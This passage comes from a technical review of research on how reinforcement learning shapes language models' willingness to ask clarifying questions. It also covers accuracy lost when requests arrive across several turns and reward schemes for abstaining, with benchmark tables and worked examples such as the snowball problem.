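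Questions are also hard to bring back once training has suppressed them. If the model asks a question in only 1% of its replies, about 92% of groups of eight replies contain no question, so a better reward introduced at that point will have few questions to reinforce.

### Whether training has made models ask less

The calculation above applies to automatic checks. When people rate the replies, it is a hypothesis that they score questions badly. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that annotators usually see only the conversation so far, not what a question would lead to, so they may prefer a complete answer that presumes one reading. The paper presents this as speculation and proposes preference labels based on simulated later turns. Herlihy and colleagues call their own version of the hypothesis a conjecture.

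Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested the effect of training more directly. They had models write the next message for the teacher, supporter or persuader in conversations between people, then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. They concluded that imitation training did not increase these and that preference training reduced them.

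In emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions made up 20.0% of messages from a Mistral model after imitation training and 16.0% from a version with preference training, but the confidence intervals overlap. Clarifying questions rose slightly, from 0.5% to 0.9%. Human supporters asked clarifying questions in 3.1% of messages, more than either version of the model, but this comparison doesn't show that preference training caused the gap.

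Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, also blame the reward. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked for an answer, even the models most inclined to clarify did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

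The models may be worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than the title suggests, since many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The task instructions were to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions regardless of training. Su and Cardie did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results are compatible with the reward explanation but don't test it.

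Some newer agents often ask the user questions. *LHAW* gave agents a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 81% to 97% of trials, depending on the benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash used it in none of the trials on one benchmark and half on another. Other parts of training can evidently outweigh whatever pressure single-turn rewards exert against asking questions.

### Where the fault lies

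It would be natural to conclude that single-turn algorithms cannot train a model for conversation. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove that they can, given the right reward. Let $Q^\pi(h,y)$ be the expected return if the model sends reply $y$ after history $h$ and then continues under its current policy $\pi$. Suppose that a new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies that are at least as good by this measure after every history:

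$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(h,y)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(h,y)\big] \quad \text{for all } h.$$

Then $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$ over whole conversations.

By assumption, using $\pi'$ for one turn and $\pi$ for the rest is no worse than using $\pi$ throughout. The same assumption applies to whatever history the first turn produces, so using $\pi'$ for the second turn too is again no worse. Repeating this step replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ in every turn of the conversation without making the result worse.

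A single-turn algorithm is therefore enough if each reply's reward equals its long-run value. If the reward for the traveller's question were 0.80 instead of 0, the same GRPO update would favour asking. In practice, developers have to estimate $Q^\pi$, and a real update won't improve every reply after every history. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) builds this kind of reward for questions by adding the information a question immediately yields to the average outcome of sampled continuations.

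Since the update rule can work, the problem must be in the inputs developers give it. The reward may ignore later turns, the prompts may all be complete, and the conversation histories may come from another policy.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments help isolate the effect of ignoring later turns. They trained a small Qwen model to negotiate with a copy of itself in six games. One version received an estimate of each message's long-run value as its reward, and a comparison version treated every turn as a separate problem. Both went through the same rounds of deployment and retraining. The scores below combine the quality of the deal with how quickly the model reached it.

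| Game | Before training | Each turn rewarded separately | Long-run value as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Treating the turns separately still improved the average score in every game, although some of the gains are within the margin of error. In the sale, where the only issue is the price, looking ahead added almost nothing. It added more in three of the four games where the sides have private preferences and trade several items or issues, but brought no gain in the fourth, the camping game. In the game with books, hats and balls, the model also learned to make more use of what its partner had revealed.

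A long-run reward doesn't help if every training prompt is complete. Then $p = 1$, so a question adds nothing and lowers the reward by $c$, and even a perfect multi-turn reward will correctly teach the model not to ask. Mathematics and code datasets with one checkable answer per prompt are close to this case. Adding incomplete prompts while still scoring only the first reply can make matters worse, because the model then learns to guess what the dataset's creator had in mind.

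Histories from another policy cause the covariate shift described earlier. Gao and colleagues compare this shift with a known problem in imitation learning, which Ross and colleagues formalised in 2011. A system that learns from an expert's examples encounters only the situations the expert got into, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

The mismatch grows as the conversation gets longer. If each of the model's replies has a 10% chance of being unlike anything in the stored transcripts, about 34% of conversations will contain at least one such reply before the model writes its fifth ($1 - 0.9^4$). Gao and colleagues' method trains on conversations that the current policy has just produced, and its advantage over single-turn methods was clearest in longer conversations.

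If the model that wrote the stored histories seldom asked questions, the new policy gets little practice at using answers, which keeps the value of its own questions low. If that model asked often, the new policy learns to book the right train after the other model has asked "Which Friday?", but it doesn't learn to ask. In use, it will face conversations in which no one has asked that question.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Fresh conversations don't help if the reward still scores each turn separately. Even with fresh conversations and a long-run reward, a model won't learn to ask clarifying questions if the prompts never leave anything out.

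### When a stated assumption beats a question

A model can give a provisional answer instead of asking a question or guessing silently. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that early assumptions and provisional answers are a rational response to training for helpfulness, because users typically expect an immediate answer that they can correct, and repeated questions frustrate that expectation.

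The model could book a train for the 18th and write, "I've taken next Friday to mean the 18th. Tell me if you meant the 11th." With probability 0.6 the assumption is right, and the traveller has nothing to answer. Otherwise, let $r$ be the probability that she notices and corrects it, and $d$ the cost of the correction, including any lost fare. The expected result is

$$0.54 + 0.4\,r\,(0.9 - d).$$

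If the traveller always corrects a wrong assumption, and correcting it subtracts 0.1, the same as answering a question, the result is 0.86. This is higher than the 0.80 from asking because only the travellers the model misunderstood have to respond. If the ticket is hard to refund and a correction subtracts 0.5, the result falls to 0.70 and asking is better. If users always answer questions and correct mistakes, stating the assumption gives the higher result when $(1-p)\,d < c$.

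Whether assuming is better than asking also depends heavily on $r$, the probability that the traveller catches a wrong assumption. Even with a correction penalty of only 0.1, $r$ has to be above about 0.81 for assuming to be better. She would probably catch a wrong date if it stood alone in a short message, but an assumption in the middle of a long report is easy to miss.

Liu and colleagues use a benchmark in which simulated users keep adding details without objecting to the model's wrong assumption, and the model takes this as agreement. Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation as a complete request, guided by rules drawn from earlier failures. They also argue that a larger model won't solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't contain the details the user left out. If the user's earlier conversations don't contain them either, the model has to get them from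 the user, by asking or by inviting a correction.

A single-turn reward doesn't encourage the model to state its assumptions either. An automatic check gives the booking for the 18th the same score whether or not the model mentions the other Friday. A learned reward model may even give a higher score to an answer that leaves the assumption unstated. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers that began with an expression of uncertainty. Among wrong answers, the reward models favoured those without such an opening. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Stating an assumption is not quite the same as expressing doubt, but a reward model may well penalise it too. The benefit of stating an assumption comes only in a later turn, when the user writes back to correct it.

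## How much accuracy is lost when a request arrives in pieces

If a user doesn't correct a wrong guess, the model may carry it through the rest of the conversation. Researchers can measure the lost accuracy by giving a model the same task twice, once in a complete prompt and once spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models' scores were 39% lower when the request came in pieces, an effect the paper calls "lost in conversation".

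### Cutting a request into shards

Laban and colleagues started from existing test problems with known answers. In one, from a set of school mathematics questions called GSM8K, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The problem becomes five shards:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is going to fight his sister.
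3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always states the aim, and the others must make sense in any order. A language model split and reworded each problem. The researchers then had models attempt it ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of shards and ten times as a shuffled list. They dropped the problem if the models' score on either list was below 80% of their score on the original, since the rewording might have lost information. Two authors reviewed the rest by hand, which left 90 to 120 problems for each of six tasks.

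GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had access to all the shards and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. For example, if the model asked how fast Jay works, the simulated user could reply with the hourly rate. Whenever the model gave a complete answer, the system extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out, and it received the score of its best answer. This scoring favours conversations over single prompts, which allow only one attempt. In a manual check, simulation errors disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of cases.

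The study compares five conditions:

- **FULL:** the original prompt in one message.
- **CONCAT:** all the shards as a list in one message.
- **SHARDED:** one shard per message.
- **RECAP:** a SHARDED conversation followed by one more message that repeats every shard.
- **SNOWBALL:** a conversation in which each message repeats the earlier shards before adding a new one. The name has nothing to do with Jay.

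### Losses across tasks and models

The models ranged from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each attempted every problem ten times in the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions, except that two models could not fit the summary task into their context. The table shows the published scores averaged over the models.

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
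|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A query in the language SQL | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

In the top four rows, an answer is either right or wrong. Captions and summaries get a score between 0 and 100.

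SHARDED scores were below FULL scores in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording accounts for little of the loss. Models that did well on complete prompts lost about as large a share as weaker ones, and extra reasoning did not prevent the loss in o3 or DeepSeek-R1. Losses varied more by task than by model. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% of its score on Code but only 35% on Actions.

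In a further experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy as soon as a request was split into two messages, though this test used only problems with eight shards, which are harder than average. The same two models also translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall. New sentences add to a translation without changing the earlier part, whereas a new fact about Jay can change the whole answer.

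### Why the paper gives different figures for the drop

The 39% is a relative loss. For each model, Laban and colleagues divided the SHARDED score by the FULL score on every task and averaged the ratios. The average across the 15 models was 61%, a loss of 39%. A fall from 20 to 10 on summaries therefore counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45 on code.

The paper's introduction also mentions a drop from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or a relative loss of 28%. A plain average of all the scores in the paper's main results gives lower levels, about 67 and 40, but a similar gap of 27 points.

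The 35% comes from the opening figure of the version that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) released under the same title in May 2025. That version's abstract already gave 39%, the ICLR version has 39% in its opening figure, and the main results are the same in both versions. The 35% therefore looks like a leftover or a mistake, and the results support 39%.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60 could mean that a model always solves six problems out of ten, or that it solves every problem six times out of ten. To separate these cases, Laban and colleagues take the set $S$ of scores from repeated runs on one problem and define

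$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

*Aptitude* $A$ measures how well the model does in its best runs. *Unreliability* $U$ is the gap between its best and worst runs. Both are calculated for each problem and then averaged.

Average aptitude fell from about 76 in FULL to 65 in SHARDED, or roughly 15%. Average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, or 112%. Most of the models could still solve many of the problems when the request arrived in pieces, but much less consistently.

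Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete prompt, but in only six of ten when the prompt is split into shards. Its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The measures describe how the failures are distributed without establishing that randomness causes them.

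Making the models less random helped only a little when requests arrived in pieces. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete prompts. In SHARDED conversations, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user also at zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs can still change a word, and a changed word early in a conversation can affect everything that follows.

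### Newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models and that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new figure compares SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. The original loss relative to CONCAT was about 36%, so the improvement may be about 3 percentage points rather than 6.

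Liu and colleagues also tested newer models on four of the tasks. They put the shards in a more logical order, but GPT-5.2's average score still fell from 91.1 to 48.5. Its mathematics score fell from 94.5 to 69.6.

In July 2026, Laban and two co-authors published *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, which also covers users who change their minds. They build each conversation backwards from an existing test problem, so that after the user's last message the task is always the original problem and the original checker can score the reply. In earlier messages, the user may leave out details, give a wrong detail and correct it later, or start with a related task. For example, the user might look for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

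GPT 5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the main comparison, had these success rates (%):

| Conversation | Math | Database | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| User adds details in two later messages | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| User corrects details twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| User changes task twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
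| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The software test has only 50 problems, so a six-point difference is three problems. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair after six changes. GPT 5.1 used its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn mostly to search through files.

In mathematics, changing the task lowered accuracy more than adding or correcting details did. Making the conversation longer did not lower accuracy by itself. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations and 87.5% when the user merely repeated messages to extend them to seven turns. When the three extra turns contained new changes instead, it scored 82.0%.

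GPT-5.1 lost just one point on mathematics when the user added details in two later messages, but GPT-5.2 lost 25 points when Liu and colleagues tested it on mathematics with the original shards. The evolving-intent benchmark, which produced the smaller loss, reveals details in fewer steps and often announces them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". These differences probably explain more of the gap than progress between model generations does, so the small loss doesn't show that newer models have mostly solved the original problem.

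The benchmark paper also reports a small experiment in which Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on evolving versions of mathematics problems, with a reward based on the final answer. Its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on complete prompts rose from 94% to 95%. This suggests that at least part of the loss comes from a lack of training on such conversations, although the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of task.

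The loss is smaller on knowledge questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), Handa and Azad split 750 multi-fact questions into clues and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. Without access to documents, the models lost 17%. The loss was 11.7% when a search system looked up documents at every turn using all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Rewording the questions as clues caused some of the loss, because it led certain search systems to the wrong documents before the models had written anything.

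### How an early answer gets in the way

Suppose Jay's shards arrive in the order listed above. After the fourth, the model knows his hourly rate and his target, so it calculates $60/20 = 3$ hours. This answer fits everything the user has mentioned. Then the fifth shard arrives. Two snowballs melting every 15 minutes makes eight an hour, so Jay's pile grows by only 12 an hour, and the correct answer is

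$$\frac{60}{20-8} = 5 \text{ hours}.$$

The model's next reply depends on the conversation history, which now includes "3 hours". The model may start again and get 5 hours, or it may try to repair its old answer. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which makes 4.2 hours. That is too low because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours. A second repair would give 4.68 hours and a third about 4.87, so the model would approach the right answer without reaching it.

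In a conversation that Laban and colleagues reproduce, the simulated user asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, and Llama 3.1 immediately invented four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant. The user then described 200 small cinnamon rolls and 300 small muffins. The model kept revising its invented list and eventually calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins. It didn't add the two figures, so its last answer was 45,000 instead of 85,000.

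In the Code and Math conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The experiment didn't control when models answered, so some of this difference may come from the problems themselves. Even the higher score was below the average of about 80 for the same two tasks with complete prompts.

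Even correct programs were 27% longer on average when the model wrote them in a SHARDED conversation. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models build on earlier attempts instead of discarding the assumptions behind them. Later work calls this tendency *contextual inertia* and tests it by editing the conversation history.

RECAP and SNOWBALL show how much repeating the user's information helps. These are average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

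| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

SNOWBALL recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. RECAP recovered about half, but it isn't a practical remedy because the last message can't be identified in advance in a real conversation.

RECAP is more useful as evidence about the cause, and it suggests that the earlier conversation itself lowers accuracy. Its final message contains the same information as CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. GPT-4o had failed in about 41% of SHARDED conversations, and it solved fewer than half of those problems after the recap. These problems were harder than average, but that cannot explain the whole shortfall. Even if they included every problem that GPT-4o fails under CONCAT, we would expect it to solve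 about 78% of them once it had all the information together.

### Whether the information is missing

Liu and colleagues explain the loss differently. In their account, answering a request involves working out the user's goal $g$ from the conversation $h$ and then carrying it out:

$$P(y \mid h) = \sum_g P(y \mid g)\,P(g \mid h).$$

One explanation is that models remain good at carrying out the task once the goal is given, $P(y \mid g)$, but infer the wrong goal from the conversation, $P(g \mid h)$. On this account, the conversation lacks the details the model needs, so it falls back on what an average user would want.

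Early in a conversation, models lack information they need. Jay's first shard, for example, doesn't include the fact that he wants 60 snowballs. But the simulated user reveals every shard by the end unless the model solves the problem sooner. CONCAT contains the same shards, and models do almost as well with it as with the original prompt. The simulator fails to reveal a shard properly in only about 4% of cases. Missing information therefore explains why early answers are wrong, but not why models fail to correct them.

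Liu and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing memory systems, that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user wants to apply them. This version of the argument is more convincing. A model that takes the user's silence as approval has all the shards but also believes that the user has accepted its assumption. This fits well with the evidence on premature answers, because the user can only seem to approve an assumption that the model has already made.

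Models in the original study kept roughly 60% of their score, so they lost about 40%. Liu and colleagues give the loss as about 60%, and cite the fact that it is nearly constant across models as further support. A similar loss across models could have many causes besides a shared picture of the average user.

Liu and colleagues call the model that rewrites the conversation the *mediator*. Another model derives the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with complete prompts that succeeded. The researchers used five problems per task for this comparison and excluded them from the test. The table shows average scores on Code, Database, Actions and Math.

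| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. On GPT-4o-mini, it did much better than an ordinary summary of the conversation (54.7) and a memory system that retrieves stored facts (56.5).

These gains are evidence against the claim that the information is missing from the conversation. The mediator's rules are general, such as collecting all the numbers the user has given, and contain nothing about the specific problem, so it must have found the details in the conversation. But the gains don't show that misjudged intent is the main cause of the lost accuracy. The answering model receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator hides earlier wrong answers as well as clarifying what the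 user wants.

The rules may also suit this simulated user better than real ones. Under one example rule, the mediator assumes users are dissatisfied unless they explicitly approved the previous solution. That is a good rule for a simulator that rarely comments on answers, but many satisfied people don't comment either.

### What the simulated conversations leave out

The simulated user states its aim at the start, eventually supplies every necessary detail, and never gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore expect larger losses with real users. For some requests, though, the losses could be smaller, because a person who sees the answer "3 hours" may object that the snowballs are melting, while the simulator usually adds the next shard. Real users also don't always split up their requests. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people recreating complete problems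 in a chat revealed everything 34% of the time.

The tasks are also short. Most fit into 8,000 tokens and all into 20,000, so the original results provide little evidence about conversations that last for hours. The results also cover only English text and tasks with fairly definite answers, not creative writing.

Finally, the models were not told that more information was coming. When GPT-4o was told that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose almost seven points on Code but fell six on Actions.

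The models also weren't told when they had all the information. A model that replied "Go on" to each of Jay's first four shards would receive all five without asking a useful question. But if it also replied "Go on" to the fifth, the conversation would end without an answer and the model would score zero.

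## Rewarding a model for not answering yet

Premature answers seem to cause part of the accuracy lost in conversation, so an obvious remedy is to reward a model for waiting until it has the facts it needs. Researchers call this *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the available information does not determine the answer. Ordinary RLVR does not reward abstention.

### Why scoring for accuracy favours a guess

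In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score for any $p$ above 0. A request for clarification also scores 0 on such a test. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, could give partial credit.

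Kalai and colleagues think benchmark scoring shapes models' behaviour through developers, who choose between models partly by their scores. In RLVR the effect is more direct, because the same kind of score is the reward.

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0, a guess earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only when

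$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

In the earlier example, an immediate booking had a 0.54 chance of success because the traveller's "next Friday" was ambiguous. The model should book if the penalty for an error is 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5, but wait if the penalty is 3, which raises it to 0.75. For a penalty of $L$, rewarding an abstention with $L/(1+L)$ and an error with nothing creates the same incentive.

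Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But when each error lost a point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. They also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often when told that an error would lose the equivalent of three or nine points. Without the double-checking, though, each still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

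The theory excludes ambiguous requests by design. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, the 2025 paper's definition of an error does not cover the mistake, because nothing in the prompt reveals it. But the model has the same incentive to guess whether it lacks a fact about the world or about the user.

### What accuracy-only training does to abstention

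When a question has no correct answer, a guess and a refusal both earn zero, so an accuracy reward favours neither. If training makes a model answer such questions more often, the model must be generalising from answerable questions, where answering sometimes earns a reward and refusing never does.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found this carry-over in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of UMWP's unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other models' refusal rates also fell. They call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax".

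One test problem originally described consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the rest average 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The researchers removed the condition that the numbers start with 1. The model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers, worked through consistent algebra and answered 37.

To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable by deleting a condition, making one vague, adding an impossible one, or removing the question or the object it refers to. A manual review found that about 87% of the alterations worked. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and gave the model a reward of 1 for saying "I don't know" to an altered problem or correctly answering an unaltered one.

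| Model | Refused unanswerable problems, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on AMC 2023, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a school competition with 40 problems. On most other tests it fell by five points or less. The smallest model lost ten points on AMC even though it hardly learned to refuse, so over-refusal can't explain the whole drop. That model didn't refuse reliably until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. When the share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

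The training also increased refusals outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the result could also mean that the models had learned to refuse factual questions whether or not they were answerable.

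*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, outdated facts or missing details. For example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as abstention, including a caveat or a clarifying question.

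The benchmark's best-known result is that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on. Both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

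More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell during the RLVR stage, but on questions with missing context the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples contained few incomplete questions. Reinforcement learning is therefore only one cause, and a better reward would not undo what the model learned by imitation.

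When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level or fell. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. If models already make this judgement, training may only need to teach them to tell the user.

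### ICPO: a reward for anything but an answer

ICPO deletes one or two conditions from mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V3 then sorts each reply to an altered question into one of seven types: answer attempt, clarification, interrogation, discussion, hedging, refusal, or missing. An answer attempt or a missing reply earns a reward of 0, and the other five types earn 1.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 600 steps with GRPO, sampling eight replies per question, and trained two more copies with standard RLVR for comparison. They tested all four on sharded GSM8K problems.

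| Model | Training | Average on six single-turn mathematics tests | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None added | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| | Standard RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| | ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None added | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| | Standard RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| | ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

ICPO gave the best multi-turn accuracy at both model sizes without lowering the single-turn average, so the models can't have been refusing many complete problems. Its multi-turn gains over standard RLVR were about 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. The paper reports a gain of about 75% "over the RLVR baseline", but that figure matches the average gain over the models before either kind of training (93% for the smaller and 57% for the larger).

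The paper also argues that RLVR makes models more likely to get lost in conversation. RLVR did make them answer incomplete questions more readily and ask less, but it also raised multi-turn accuracy by 9 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger, more than ICPO then added. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to better mathematics. A model that calculates more reliably can gain more from that than it loses by answering too early. The paper doesn't give the models' scores on the same GSM8K problems with each problem given in a single prompt, so it is unclear whether the gap between complete and sharded problems grew or shrank.

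Part of ICPO's advantage may come from keeping the model's replies varied. Under standard RLVR, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, fell to about 0.1, while under ICPO it stayed near 0.3. Wang and colleagues therefore compared ICPO with methods that prevent this drop without using incomplete questions. The best of them, RL-PLUS, brought the 7B model to 51.6, about halfway between standard RLVR and ICPO, so the rest of ICPO's gain is better evidence that the reward itself helps.

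### RLAAR: abstaining until the last piece arrives

ICPO trains on isolated replies, so the model never experiences what happens after it holds back. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, train on whole conversations instead. Their method, RLAAR, uses three kinds of rollout:

- **Solvable-Single:** the model gets the complete problem in one message and earns 1 for a correct answer.
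- **Solvable-Multi:** the model gets one shard per message, replies to each, and earns 1 if its reply to the last shard is correct.
- **Unsolvable-Multi:** the conversation stops before all the shards have arrived, and the model earns 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

Only the last reply affects the reward, but the model cannot predict which reply will be last. If it guesses after the second of five shards and the conversation stops there, it gets no reward. If the conversation continues, abstaining at that point does not reduce the reward. The best policy is therefore to abstain whenever information is missing, provided the model can detect this.

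When it can't tell, the mix of rollouts matters. Suppose the model has just read the last message of a conversation, $u$ is the probability that shards are missing, and $s$ is its chance of solving the complete problem. An answer earns $(1-u)s$ on average and an abstention earns $u$, so abstaining pays when

$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

For a model that solves 60% of complete problems, the threshold is 0.375. If the model could not tell at all whether a problem was complete, $u$ would be the share of unsolvable conversations in training. It should then always answer if that share is 10% and always abstain if it is 50%. On harder tasks $s$ is smaller, which lowers the threshold, so the model should abstain at lower values of $u$.

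RLAAR also makes training harder in steps, because a model that begins with five-message conversations seldom earns a reward to learn from. It starts with complete problems and records the model's average reward as a baseline. It then moves to two shards and adds another whenever the model's recent average reaches 80% of the baseline. A model that averaged 0.70 on complete problems would have to reach 0.56 before moving on. After the five-shard level, the number of shards varies at random.

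Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems, with 10% of the multi-turn rollouts unsolvable. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy before and after training. Training did not include the "Database" or "Actions" tasks.

| Task | All shards in one message, before | After | One shard per message, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.4 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
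| Code | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| Database | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
| Actions | 99.0 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 52.3 |

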